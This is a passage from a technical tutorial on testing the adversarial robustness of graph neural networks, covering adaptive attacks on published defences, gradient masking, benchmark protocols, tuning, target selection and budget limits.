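The step size needs as much care as the number of steps. If it is too small, the values never reach the budget, and if it is too large, they jump back and forth between rounds. Geisler and colleagues scale it with the budget, and Mujkanovic and colleagues sometimes had to cap the size of the gradients to keep PGD stable. Testers should tune these settings separately for each model, because settings that work on a GCN can make an attack on another model look much weaker than it is.

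## Adapting the attack to the defence

An attack computed on an undefended GCN is a weak test of a defended model, because it may use its budget on changes that the defence undoes. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows every detail of the defence and chooses changes to get around it. Before 2022, almost nobody had tested a graph defence this way.

### Flips that the filter removes

Suppose an attacker wants the model to mistake Carla, whose sport share is 0.8, for a music fan. Her margin is 0.40 in the simplified one-layer GCN from the first section. Two flips, adding a false friendship with Dan and removing the real one with Ben, lower the margin to −0.13 and change the prediction.

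Now the operator adds a filter that deletes every link between users whose sport shares differ by more than 0.5. It keeps all the real friendships. Carla and Dan differ by 0.7, so the filter deletes their link, which wastes half of the attacker's budget. Carla's margin is 0.22 and the prediction is correct. A tester who stopped here would report that the filter defeats the attack.

An attacker who knows the threshold looks for false links that pass it. Suppose the network also contains Finn and Gina, two music fans with a sport share of 0.35 and one friend each. They differ from Carla by only 0.45. Removing Carla's link to Ben and adding links to Finn and Gina lowers her margin to −0.08. The filter has therefore raised the number of flips needed to misclassify Carla from two to three, a much smaller improvement than the first test suggested.

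Jaccard-GCN is a filter of this kind. To adapt Nettack to it, Mujkanovic and colleagues only had to exclude the links that the filter would drop, and they had a first working attack in about half an hour.

Many defences share a weakness, which is that they are designed around the links that one attack, often Nettack, adds to the graph. Researchers notice that these links join dissimilar nodes or disturb the fine detail of the graph, then build a defence that removes links with that property. *GPromptShield* (2026) describes how an attacker can respond by treating the same property as a constraint and searching only among links that look normal. If a defence relies on an extra term in its training loss, the attacker can add that term to the attack loss.

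### Gradient masking

A defence can also defeat a gradient attack through gradient masking, where the defended model's gradients are missing, tiny or misleading even though harmful changes to the graph still exist. A hard threshold causes masking because a link just below the threshold has no effect until it crosses. Numerically unstable steps also cause it. In research on images, Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine defences they studied, and all seven had depended on masked gradients.

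To check for masking, a tester should run both a gradient attack and a gradient-free attack on the defended model, with the same targets and budget. For the gradient-free attack, brute force suits single nodes and EvA suits a whole test set. The tester should also run a transfer attack, which applies changes computed on other models to the defended model. If a gradient-free or transfer attack succeeds where the gradient attack fails, the gradient attack was weak, and its failure doesn't show that the defence is strong.

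Results from Ngo and colleagues show why this comparison is useful. They attacked RGCN on Cora with PR-BCD after training, once with gradients from RGCN itself and once with gradients from a GCN. With two flips per target, the direct attack caused RGCN to misclassify 49% of the targets, and the transferred attack 58%. An attacker with full access to RGCN could have used the transferred flips, so the direct attack underestimated the possible damage by at least nine percentage points. Ngo and colleagues call the differences between the two versions marginal, which is fair for most of their settings, but similar results from both could mean that the direct attack was poorly adapted.

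EvA, a gradient-free attack, beats the gradient-based PR-BCD even on an undefended GCN, where nothing masks the gradients, so a gap between the two kinds of attack does not always come from the defence. The tester should therefore also measure the gap on the undefended baseline. A much wider gap on the defended model suggests masking.

### The six steps

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by whether they clean the graph, change the training or change the architecture. They then chose seven to attack, mostly the most cited in each category: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, ProGNN, GRAND, GNNGuard, RGCN and Soft-Median-GDC. They made the choice before running any experiments and reported every result, so they could not pick only the defences that broke. Their procedure has six steps:

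1. **Understand the defence.** Find out whether it filters links, adds terms to the training loss or changes how the GNN combines neighbours, since each calls for a different attack.
2. **Probe for obvious weaknesses.** Transfer changes from a closely related model, and try brute force on single nodes.
3. **Run a gradient attack on the defended model.** Start with FGA, which needs only one gradient and so makes it quick to try ideas. Then move to PGD, or for poisoning to an attack that computes gradients through training.
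4. **Repair the gradients.** Replace any step that blocks or destabilises them with a smooth substitute, or leave it out. For Soft-Median-GDC, this meant dropping a hard filter from the preprocessing.
5. **Adjust the attack loss.** Use one that rises only when the attack gets stronger, such as the margin for a single node or the tanh margin for a whole test set.
6. **Tune the attack.** Try other step sizes, numbers of steps and optimisers.

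The tester uses the simplified model in step 4 only to find the flips. The tester must score them on the complete defence, with every filter switched back on, because nobody would use the simplified model.

For poisoning in step 3, they developed Meta-PGD, which works like PGD but retrains the model in each round:

$$P^{(t)} = \Pi_\Delta\left(P^{(t-1)} + \alpha_t\, \nabla_P\, \ell_{\text{attack}}\left(f_{\theta(P)}(A+P, X),\, y\right)\right)$$

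Here $P$ contains the partial link changes, $\theta(P)$ is the set of weights after training on the partly changed graph, $\alpha_t$ is the step size and $\Pi_\Delta$ projects the changes back into the budget. As in Metattack, the gradient is backpropagated through all of training. The search sometimes got stuck when it started from a clean graph, so Mujkanovic and colleagues also allowed it to start from the changes found against another model.

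### Breaking SVD-GCN

SVD-GCN's low-rank approximation erases most of Nettack's false links. Gradient attacks have trouble as well, because the gradients of the approximation change wildly when the graph changes a little. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about three days to get around both problems:

1. They started with FGA, so that they could test each idea quickly.
2. They wrote the attacked graph as $A + \delta A$, where $\delta A$ contains only the attacker's changes. The approximation of $A$ itself then stays fixed and needs no gradient.
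3. They looked at the eigenvectors of $A$ that the approximation keeps. These are the directions that describe the strongest patterns, and each turned out to depend heavily on a few nodes. A change to the links of those nodes mostly survives the approximation.
4. They gave every pair of nodes a weight that estimates how much of a new link would survive.
5. They replaced the unstable step with a stable one:

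$$\text{LRA}(A + \delta A) \;\approx\; \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{Q_{ii} + Q_{jj}}{2}$$

LRA is the low-rank approximation and $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The matrix $Q = \sum_k v_k v_k^{\top}$ is built from the eigenvectors $v_k$ that the approximation keeps. Its diagonal entry $Q_{ii}$ is close to 1 if the approximation preserves changes at node $i$ and close to 0 if it erases them.

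6. They used the same weights in the other attacks. Nettack's score for a link now includes the weight, and brute force skips links with a weight below 0.2.
7. They scored the resulting flips on the original SVD-GCN.

Suppose $Q_{ii}$ is 0.9 for a popular account and 0.1 for each of two ordinary ones. A link from an ordinary account to the popular one gets a weight of 0.5, while a link between the two ordinary accounts gets 0.1. Other things being equal, the attacker now prefers the link to the popular account. This fits the successful attacks, which mainly connected nodes to others with many links.

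With a budget of 2% of the links in Cora ML, the adapted global attack lowered SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%, far worse than an undefended GCN. Designing an attack with knowledge of the defence does not guarantee that the attack will be strong. The adaptive attack in the original SVD-GCN paper did much less damage, even though it allowed fractional changes to every link in the graph.

### Breaking ProGNN

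ProGNN has several protective parts, and no single insight was enough to defeat it. PGD found changes that worked only if ProGNN later trained from the same random starting weights. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by training several stand-in models from different starting weights and picking one at random in each PGD step. They left out the penalty that favours low rank because it slowed training and blocked the gradients through it. Random restarts helped when PGD got stuck, and Meta-PGD worked only after they started it from changes found against a GCN.

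### What the adaptive attacks found

Mujkanovic and colleagues used Cora ML and Citeseer, and randomly split each five times into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes. For attacks on single nodes, they drew 120 targets per split, 20 from each of six groups by number of links: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8–10 and 15–25. These attacks could change up to twice as many links as the target had. Global attacks could change up to 15% of all links.

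They gave the defences favourable conditions by retuning each one to resist adaptive attacks without losing clean accuracy, because many were fragile with their published settings. They tuned the GCN in the same way. For each attack budget, they kept the strongest result from all their attacks, including changes transferred from other models.

For comparison, they also ran non-adaptive attacks, with changes computed on an ordinary GCN. They used Nettack for single nodes and the strongest of several attacks for the whole test set, so the non-adaptive global test was already harder than most published ones. Robustness scores were still 40% lower on average under the adaptive attacks than under the non-adaptive ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 85% of the comparisons. The score summarises accuracy over many budgets, and for global attacks it counts only accuracy above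 the MLP baseline, so a 40% lower score does not mean that accuracy fell by 40 percentage points.

Under global attack, almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their original papers reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML, so these gains may not carry over to other graphs.

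Different attacks worked against different defences. False links to well-connected nodes broke SVD-GCN, whereas deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. Deletion is a natural choice against a filter that discards false links, because the filter cannot restore a real link once it is gone. The attacker in Carla's network exploited this by removing Ben.

When the researchers transferred global attacks between models on Cora ML, the attack designed for the tested model was the strongest in 15 of 16 cases. Changes designed for ProGNN transferred well to other models.

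### A set of ready-made attacks

Mujkanovic and colleagues published the changed graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A tester runs the new model on each graph and compares its accuracy with that of the undefended GCN. If the model's advantage disappears on any graph, the defence is not robust in the worst case, and the tester doesn't need to design a new attack to show this. The test takes so little work that evaluations of new defences should almost always include it.

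Passing proves much less than failing, because every graph contains an attack on some other model. For example, if SVD-GCN had been invented after the collection appeared, it would have partly passed the graphs made for the other six defences and the GCN. None of those graphs would have revealed its weakness, because the attack that breaks it looks so different from the rest.

### Robust aggregation since 2022

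*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) explains why models such as Soft-Median-GDC still fail under larger attacks and proposes an alternative, RUNG.

Let $y$ be the distance between the representations of two linked nodes. In a GCN, a neighbour's pull on a node grows with $y$, so very different neighbours do the most harm. Soft-Median and a related model, TWIRLS, roughly give each link the weight $1/y$. The pull, which is the weight times the distance, is then 1 at any distance. No single false neighbour can dominate, but ten of them still pull ten times as hard as one. RUNG uses the weight

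$$W = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{y} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold. With $\gamma = 1$, the pull is 0.8 at a distance of 0.2, 0.5 at a distance of 0.5, and zero from a distance of 1 onwards. Adding more very different neighbours therefore has no further effect.

Hou and colleagues attacked RUNG and 18 other models directly with PGD. The table shows the percentage of target nodes in Cora ML that selected models still classified correctly. The budget is relative to the target's number of links. HANG has layers modelled on differential equations, and GARNET learns a low-rank version of the graph.

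| Model | Clean | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| GRAND | 84.0 | 47.3 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| HANG | 83.1 | 71.2 | 60.1 | 39.5 | 5.6 |
| GARNET | 82.4 | 70.9 | 61.9 | 42.7 | 9.6 |
| TWIRLS | 83.3 | 71.3 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| Soft-Median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.7 |
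| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |

RUNG is the only model that held up at every attack budget. At 100%, an attacker can remove all of a target's real links, so a model is unlikely to beat the MLP, but RUNG comes within two points of it. At 20%, RUNG leads Soft-Median by only 2.6 points, with standard deviations of 7 and 14 points across the splits.

RUNG helps less against global attacks. With 10% of the links changed, RUNG scored 75.7% and Soft-Median 75.5%. With 40% changed, RUNG scored 65.1%, almost the same as the MLP's 65.0%, while Soft-Median fell to 58.1% and the GCN to 48.4%.

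The evidence for RUNG would be stronger with a search attack such as EvA. RUNG gives zero weight to a false link beyond its threshold, so the gradient gives the attacker almost no reason to add it. That is correct as long as the rest of the graph stays the same, but another flip could bring the two nodes closer together and make the link count. A gradient that scores each link separately would miss this combination. Hou and colleagues also tried transferring changes from every other model, and none did more harm than the direct attack. This is a good sign, although those changes were all designed for models without RUNG's threshold.

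Ngo and colleagues tested RUNG on two heterophilous graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, with attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. RUNG misclassified at most 5.6% of the targets when the changes came after training (evasion), but the rate reached 29% on Squirrel and 32% on Chameleon when they came before training (poisoning).

GNNGuard shows how much the choice of attack can change a ranking. Ngo and colleagues found it the best defence on homophilous graphs, but they did not test attacks designed around a particular defence, which they considered unrealistic. With one flip per target on Cora after training, GNNGuard misclassified at most 8.4% of the targets, compared with up to 32% for a GCN. In PGD tests by Hou and colleagues, GNNGuard was only 3 points ahead of the GCN at a 20% budget. The two studies used different targets and budgets, but GNNGuard's large lead came against attacks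 that were not designed around its filter.

### Graph transformers

Graph transformers had no adaptive tests until *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, which covers five: Graphormer, SAN, GRIT, GPS and Polynormer. Attacking these models requires the same kind of repair as step 4, even though they are not defences. The repair uses the smooth substitutes described in the last section, which must also add little running time or memory use.

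SAN describes each node's position by eigenvectors, whose gradients are unstable when two eigenvalues are nearly equal. The attack therefore estimates how a small change to the clean graph would shift its eigenvectors. The attack on SVD-GCN similarly avoids recomputing that model's approximation. The attack on GRIT needed no substitute calculation, because GRIT uses random-walk probabilities, which already change smoothly with link strength.

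In one test, models classified graphs as real or fake news. Each graph contained a news article and the users who shared it, and the attacker added users from other graphs as new sharers. Changing 2% of the links could halve a model's accuracy, and some transformers were considerably less robust than a GCN. The adaptive attack was usually the strongest.

SAN was surprisingly robust in this test. However, on a set of Reddit discussions, changes transferred from a GCN harmed SAN more than the attack designed for it did, possibly because the estimated eigenvectors added noise to the gradients. This suggests that the gradient attack on SAN was weak, so the good result on fake news may overstate SAN's robustness. The overall comparison uses the strongest of nine attacks on each model, which reduces the risk of overrating SAN but does not remove it.

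### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking the model during training so that it learns to classify the attacked graphs correctly. In the fake-news tests, this made Graphormer, which had been one of the weakest models, much more robust, but it hardly helped a GCN. A likely reason is that link counts fix the weight a GCN gives each neighbour, whereas Graphormer can learn to give suspicious neighbours less weight.

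Akhondzadeh and colleagues also found only a small gain for GNNs trained on EvA's attacks. They warn that in the transductive setting, a model attacked after training could achieve perfect robustness by memorising the clean graph, and that adversarial training can encourage this. Such a model would fail on new nodes, so their main tests kept the test nodes out of the training graph.

Poisoning is harder still. Mujkanovic and colleagues excluded adversarial training from their study partly because a defender facing poisoning has only the damaged graph. Training the model to resist further changes to that graph could reinforce the ones the attacker already made. An adaptive attacker would also have to compute gradients through a training run that includes many attacks, which takes a great deal of computation.

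### Adaptive tests by the designers of new defences

More papers on new defences now include an adaptive test, but some of these tests are limited. *Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution* (2024) averages 100 runs for its non-adaptive attacks but reports a single run for the adaptive ones. One run is not enough to tell whether a small lead over GNNGuard or Soft-Median-GDC is due to chance.

*RGDM* (2026) adds artificial structure to the graph before training. In its adaptive test, Metattack changes 25% of the links in the resulting graph, and the defence still improves the final GNN. This is a demanding test of the training step, but it does not cover attacks on the original graph. An attacker in a real system would usually change that graph, and could choose changes that lead the defence to generate harmful structure.

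Other researchers have reported that their own defences failed. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) studies models trained on many graphs so that they can be used on new ones. It tests four defences, and all four fail against an adaptive attacker. The defence that worked best against fixed attacks standardised the model's internal representations, but the adaptive attacker computed gradients through this step and recovered the full effect of the attack.

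Detecting the attacks worked better than neutralising them. The same study built a detector from clean representations only and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the GFT model, the detector still scored about 0.87 when the attacker tried to evade it. On GraphAny, the attacker could push the score towards 0.5, but only by letting the attack's success rate fall from 37% to 12%. The detector was much weaker on ZeroG, where it scored 0.66.

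## Splits, tuning, target nodes and budgets

Even a well-adapted attack gives a misleading comparison if one model faced easier targets or received more tuning than another. Results for Nettack suggest how much such choices can matter. With five link changes per target on Cora, Ngo and colleagues found that Nettack made a GCN misclassify 63.7% of its targets. For the same budget and graph, *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports success rates of only 19.5% for Nettack and 23.0% for SepAttack, a faster attack that it introduces. The 44-point gap between the two Nettack results probably comes from the set-up, such as the model's training, the choice of targets or the way of counting a success. SepAttack's lead over Nettack is less than a tenth of that gap, and their scores fit 46 and 39 successes out of 200, a difference of seven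 nodes.

A fair comparison keeps five things equal:

- Every model uses the same random divisions of the nodes into training, validation and test sets, and there are several of these splits.
- Every model, defended or not, gets its settings from a search on clean validation data.
- Every tuned model trains several times from different random starting weights.
- Every attack aims at the same target nodes.
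- Every attack may make the same number of changes.

### A protocol with 453,000 experiments

Ngo and colleagues built most of these controls into a study of 453,461 experiments, 78% of which went into tuning. They tested four undefended and nine defended models on six graphs. Of the seven attacks, six came from earlier papers: Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA (which searches only a small subgraph around the target) and GOttack (which considers only nodes in certain structural positions). The seventh, L1D-RND, is their own simple baseline. For each graph except OGB-arXiv, the procedure was:

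1. Divide the nodes at random into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes. Do this five times.
2. On each split, train the model on the clean graph with every combination of settings from a fixed list. Keep the combination with the best validation result.
3. Train the chosen model three times.
4. Each time, pick 50 test nodes that the model classifies correctly.
5. Attack one target with a budget of one to five link changes, computed on a surrogate that went through the same kind of tuning.
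6. Check whether the trained model now misclassifies the target (evasion). Then retrain the model on the changed graph and check again (poisoning).
7. Undo the changes and move on to the next target.

Each reported percentage averages 5 × 3 × 50 = 750 predictions. The published pseudocode contains two mistakes that a tester should correct before copying it. It gives a score of 1 to a correct prediction, although the results count misclassifications. Its tuning routine also passes the test nodes to the training step where the text calls for validation nodes, which would let information about the test set influence the choice of settings.

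The same study lists what earlier papers on these attacks left out. Nettack's original evaluation gave no standard deviations, and FGA's did not include code. The GOttack paper, which shares four authors with the study, used fixed settings and did not repeat its tests over different splits.

### Tuning

An operator would normally pick the model with the best validation accuracy, so a test of an untuned model is a test of a model nobody would deploy. Ngo and colleagues repeated their attacks on models with fixed settings and found that tuning changed the misclassification rate by 5.2 percentage points on average, with changes ranging from a 16-point drop to a 19-point rise. For SGA poisoning attacks on GIN, the difference averaged 15.3 points over the five budgets. Tuned models were usually easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but on PubMed tuning sometimes made models more robust, especially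 GraphSAGE. Testers therefore cannot correct results from untuned models by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Many studies still use the same settings for every model. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, trained eight kinds of GNN for 200 rounds each with a dropout rate of 0.5, and averaged ten runs. Averaging reduces the effect of random starting weights, but it doesn't correct for training a model for too few or too many rounds.

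Averaging also cannot correct a faulty attack. Wu and colleagues used Nettack against a GCN on artificial graphs that differed in the share of links between communities. With four changes per target, accuracy was 10% on the graph where 4% of links crossed between communities and 93% on the graph where 6% did. They concluded that some irregularity in the training graph makes a GCN more robust. But on the 6% graph, accuracy was only 61% with two changes per target, so the larger attack did much less harm than the smaller one. An error in the attack or a different set of targets is at least as likely to explain the 93%.

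Equal tuning also requires a similar number of attempts for each model. The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues had 2,187 possible combinations of settings for the GCN and 4,374 for GRAND, but only 48 for GNNGuard and 6 for Jaccard-GCN. A longer list offers more chances of finding good settings. A tester could instead try the same number of randomly drawn combinations for every model.

Tuning on clean data can put a defence at a disadvantage. Suppose a filter can delete links between users whose sport shares differ by more than 0.5 or by more than 0.9. If the 0.9 threshold gives slightly higher accuracy on the clean graph, tuning selects it, even though it lets more false links through. Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided this by tuning each defence for robustness against attacks. Either approach is fair if the undefended GCN is tuned the same way. A tester who tunes with attacks should use different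 ones in the final test, or the settings may suit only the attacks used for tuning.

### Which nodes to attack

Most papers follow the Nettack paper and target the 10 correctly classified nodes with the highest margin, the 10 with the lowest, and 20 chosen at random. On a sparse graph, this selection contains few nodes with many links. Ngo and colleagues instead chose five groups of 10: the nodes with the most links, the fewest links, the highest margin and the lowest margin, and a random group.

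The number of links a target had strongly affected how often the models misclassified it. Across seven attacks, the undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of the nodes with the most links. The next table groups targets by their number of links and gives the percentage misclassified in each group, averaged over the four undefended models and three strong attacks (Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD).

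| Links of the target | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 |
| 5 | 61 | 47 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 |

Dilution explains most of this decline, since one false link makes up a third of the average for a node with one real neighbour but only a twelfth for a node with ten. The decline is not perfectly smooth. Cora papers with 12 links had a rate of 47%, though the standard deviation was 41 points.

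Using the number of links as a criterion for choosing targets lowered the attacks' misclassification rates by 9.8 points on average, and by 26 points for PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed with three changes. Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier tests exaggerated how fragile GNNs are. This is true for networks in which most nodes have many links. On Cora, however, nodes have four links on average, so a sample in which every fifth target is among the best-connected papers makes the GNN look safer than it is for a typical paper. Only the ten random nodes are a fair sample of the correctly classified ones, so the average over all 50 targets does not estimate the share of a graph's nodes that are at risk. Reporting the five groups separately would be better, as would drawing more random nodes, since ten per run leave a large sampling error.

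The protocol also does not give every model the same targets. It selects them by each model's own predictions and margins, so the targets for GraphSAGE and a GCN are partly different. To compare models, a tester could choose the targets from the nodes that every model classifies correctly on the clean graph. This favours easy nodes, so the tester should report how many nodes the rule excludes.

### Rankings that depend on the graph

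Nettack was the strongest attack on undefended models when the graph was homophilous and the weakest when it was not. The table gives averages of the ranks that Ngo and colleagues list for each model and setting, where 1 is the most damaging of the seven attacks.

| Attack | Cora, Citeseer, PubMed | Squirrel, Chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| FGA | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| PR-BCD | 3.9 | 2.9 |
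| L1D-RND | 6.3 | 3.1 |

Their summary gives somewhat different ranks for the heterophilous graphs (5.5 for Nettack and 2.3 for L1D-RND), but the order reverses in both versions. On Squirrel, a GCN misclassified 1.9% of the targets after a single change by Nettack and 69.9% after one by PR-BCD. A tester who used only Nettack would have concluded that an undefended GCN is almost impossible to attack on this graph.

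After one change, the undefended models misclassified an average of 34% of targets on the heterophilous graphs and 28% on the homophilous ones. After five changes, the averages were 47% on the heterophilous graphs and 52% on the homophilous ones. Which type of graph appears more vulnerable can therefore depend on the budget.

OGB-arXiv was too large for most of the attacks. FGA and PGD ran out of memory, and Nettack took about 21 minutes per target for a single change, or more than 17 hours for 50 targets. The other three attacks finished, but only on GCN and GraphSAGE, with one split and three runs. SGA was the strongest, making the GCN misclassify 36.7% of the targets with one change and 58.7% with five. PR-BCD reached 23.3% and 39.3%, and L1D-RND 16.0% and 36.7%. Geisler and colleagues designed PR-BCD for large graphs, but it was only a few points ahead of L1D-RND, which does not use a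 model.

### A baseline without a model

L1D-RND chooses each change as follows:

1. Toss a coin to decide whether to add or remove a link.
2. To add one, draw a random sample of nodes that the target has no link to, and link the target to the one with the most links.
3. To remove one, draw a random sample of the target's original neighbours. For each, add up the sizes of all feature values of that neighbour and its own neighbours. Remove the link to the neighbour with the highest total.

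The attacker needs the links and features but no labels, surrogate model or gradients. Attacking 50 targets on Cora with one change each took 0.17 seconds, compared with 159 seconds for PR-BCD.

Linking the target to a popular node is normally a poor attack on a citation graph. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Fang et al., 2025) found that successful attacks usually link the target to nodes of another class that have few links. A GCN gives such nodes more weight than popular ones. This fits L1D-RND's low rank on undefended models.

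However, Ngo and colleagues found that L1D-RND was the strongest of the seven attacks against defended models on the homophilous graphs in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. These counts cover three graphs, five budgets and only three of the nine defended models. L1D-RND was the strongest attack on GRAND in 26 of 30 settings but came last in every setting on Jaccard-GCN. With two changes on Cora, it made GRAND misclassify 63.5% of the targets, compared with 30.0% for Nettack. GRAND spreads features over several steps, so a link to a popular node probably brings in features from a large part of the graph. Jaccard-GCN deletes links between dissimilar nodes, and L1D-RND ignores similarity when it adds a link.

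L1D-RND's wins mainly show a weakness in the other six attacks, which all computed their changes on undefended surrogates. Any new test should include a baseline that takes as little compute as L1D-RND, and plain random flips, which L1D-RND beat by 5.2 points on average.

The baseline also shows why a tester should look at individual runs. On Squirrel, one change by L1D-RND made a GCN misclassify 24.9% of the targets on average, with a standard deviation of 33.1 points. These figures fit a misclassification rate of about 70% in a third of the runs and about 2% in the rest, which would happen if the coin toss gave an addition for every target under one of the three random seeds and a removal for every target under the other two. If so, adding a link to a popular node is very harmful on Squirrel, removing a link is nearly harmless, and the average of 24.9% describes neither effect. Tossing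 the coin separately for each target would prevent this.

### When a score of zero is a warning

GNNGuard got its perfect score on Chameleon (see the first section) by deleting every link. On Squirrel, it misclassified 31% of the targets after a single change and was the second-worst of eight defences.

Averaged over the attacks, a single change after training made GRAND misclassify 19.1% of the targets on the homophilous graphs and 3.3% on the heterophilous ones. Ngo and colleagues treat low rates on the heterophilous graphs as successful defence in their main text, but in their appendix they describe GRAND's drop as a sharp deterioration. Since every target starts out correctly classified, a lower rate can only mean that fewer predictions changed. The model may have resisted the false links, or it may make little use of any links.

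The misclassification rate cannot distinguish these cases. A classifier that gives every node the same class also has a rate of zero, because its few correct predictions never change. The tester should report clean accuracy next to the misclassification rate, compare it with the MLP baseline, and count the links that remain after a filter runs. Deleting all links, as Coşkun and colleagues did, shows whether the model depends on them at all.

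### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, an earlier attempt to standardise these tests, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) included attacks that change existing links but focused on node injection, which they considered more realistic. In their injection setting, the attacker may add a limited number of nodes, each with a limited number of links and with features inside a fixed range. The attacker sees the whole graph except the test labels, doesn't know the model or its defence, and may query the model a limited number of times.

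The model is trained without the test nodes and attacked afterwards. Zheng and colleagues chose this setup because the test nodes in a 2020 competition were already present during training, so a defender could memorise the genuine nodes and recognise any new node as the attacker's.

They also took the number of links into account from the start. They ranked all nodes by number of links, dropped the lowest and highest 5%, and divided the rest into three equal parts. A random 10% of the nodes from each part formed an easy, a medium and a hard test set, where "easy" means easy to attack. On their largest graph, which has 659,574 nodes, an injection attack called TDGIA lowered the accuracy of an undefended GAT from 59.9% to 42.4% on the easy set, from 68.4% to 62.5% on the medium set, and from 75.8% to 75.0% on the hard set.

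The leaderboard ranks defences by a weighted accuracy, with weights proportional to 1 for the most damaging attack, 1/4 for the next, 1/9 for the third and so on. With five attacks and the clean graph, the worst result gets 67% of the total weight, which favours models without a serious weakness. For the undefended GAT on the easy set, the plain average is 55.7% and the weighted one 47.5%. Two general techniques, layer normalisation (which keeps each node's values on a common scale) and adversarial training, did better than specialised defences.

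Unlike the later benchmark, this one covers neither poisoning nor attacks on single chosen nodes, and it does not separate homophilous from heterophilous graphs. Dropping the lowest 5% of nodes also removes some of those that are easiest to attack. The published error bars only show the variation across ten repeats of each attack on a model trained once, since every accuracy without an attack has an error of exactly zero. A new split or new starting weights could change the results by much more.

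### How large a budget can be

Counting a changed prediction as an error assumes that the correct answer has stayed the same. That assumption becomes doubtful if an attacker replaces all of a paper's citations. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) measured how soon it fails. They used artificial graphs generated by rules they had set, so they could calculate the most likely class of any node before and after an attack.

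Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes of the same class share a link with a probability of $p$ = 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with $q$ = 0.15%, which gives about as many links of each kind per node as on Cora. The features of the two classes overlap, and a number $K$ measures how far apart their averages are. For a node whose neighbours all have known labels, the evidence for its original class is roughly

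$$\text{log-odds} \approx \text{feature evidence} + \ln\frac{p}{q}\,\left(n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{other}}\right)$$

where $n_{\text{same}}$ and $n_{\text{other}}$ count its neighbours in each class. The original class is the more likely one while the total is above zero. The factor $\ln(p/q)$ is about 1.44, and the feature evidence averages $K^2/2$. Take a node with three neighbours of its own class and one of the other. With $K = 1$, the total is 0.5 + 1.44 × 2 ≈ 3.4. Two false links to the other class lower it to 0.5, and a third lowers it to −0.9. At that point, even a perfect classifier would change its answer. With $K = 3$, the features are much more informative and it takes six false links.

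The table gives the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed when Gosch and colleagues added links to the other class. The second column shows how accurate the best possible classifier is without the links.

| $K$ | Accuracy from features alone | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | As many as the node has | Two more than it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4 | 9.1 | 25.7 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
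| 3 | 92.6 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

The original Nettack paper sets the budget at two more changes than the target node has links. When the features carry little information, that many changes give nearly every node a different most likely class, so a model that keeps its old predictions is ignoring good evidence. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. They measure robustness as the number of changes a prediction withstands, divided by the node's number of links, and then calculate the share of that robustness that lies beyond the point where the most likely class changes. For a GCN with $K = 0.5$, this share was 30.3% under a weak attack and 11.4% under Nettack. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads known labels along the links, reduced the share under the weak attack to 20.9%.

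The same calculation is impossible for Cora because nobody knows the exact rules behind a real graph. But Gosch and colleagues found that a GCN's prediction for a typical paper with one link in Cora-ML stayed the same after a weak attack added more than ten false links, which makes over-robustness plausible there too.

False citations do not change what a paper is about, and a spammer who buys friendships remains a spammer, so an operator would want the model to keep flagging the spammer. But the argument of Gosch and colleagues concerns what a model can infer from the graph. If the false links look exactly like genuine ones, no classifier can separate this spammer from an honest user with the same posts and friends. An error at such a budget reflects the limits of the data, not a fault in the model. Some changes are also genuine, and if Ann really replaces her sports friends with music fans,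 a model that never changes its prediction will be wrong about her.

The problem matters less for comparing models, because rankings stayed the same with and without the correction when the attack was strong, though they could change considerably when it was weak. For absolute claims, the budget should be small relative to the target's number of links. A tester could report results for every budget from one change up to that number, and treat anything larger as a stress test. Global budgets also need a limit per node. On Cora, 5% of the links is about 263 changes, and without such a limit an attacker could use dozens of them on one paper.

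### Practical attackers and the worst case

Ngo and colleagues leave out adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, because they want to measure robustness in practice, where they believe neither side knows the other's model or strategy. Fixed attacks also make results easier to compare, because the strength of an adaptive attack depends on the skill and patience of whoever designs it. Defences that fail in the worst case can still be useful. In these tests, the defences reduced the average misclassification rate under Nettack from 49.1% to 32.2% when the changes were made after training, and from 53.6% to 23.6% when they were made before training.

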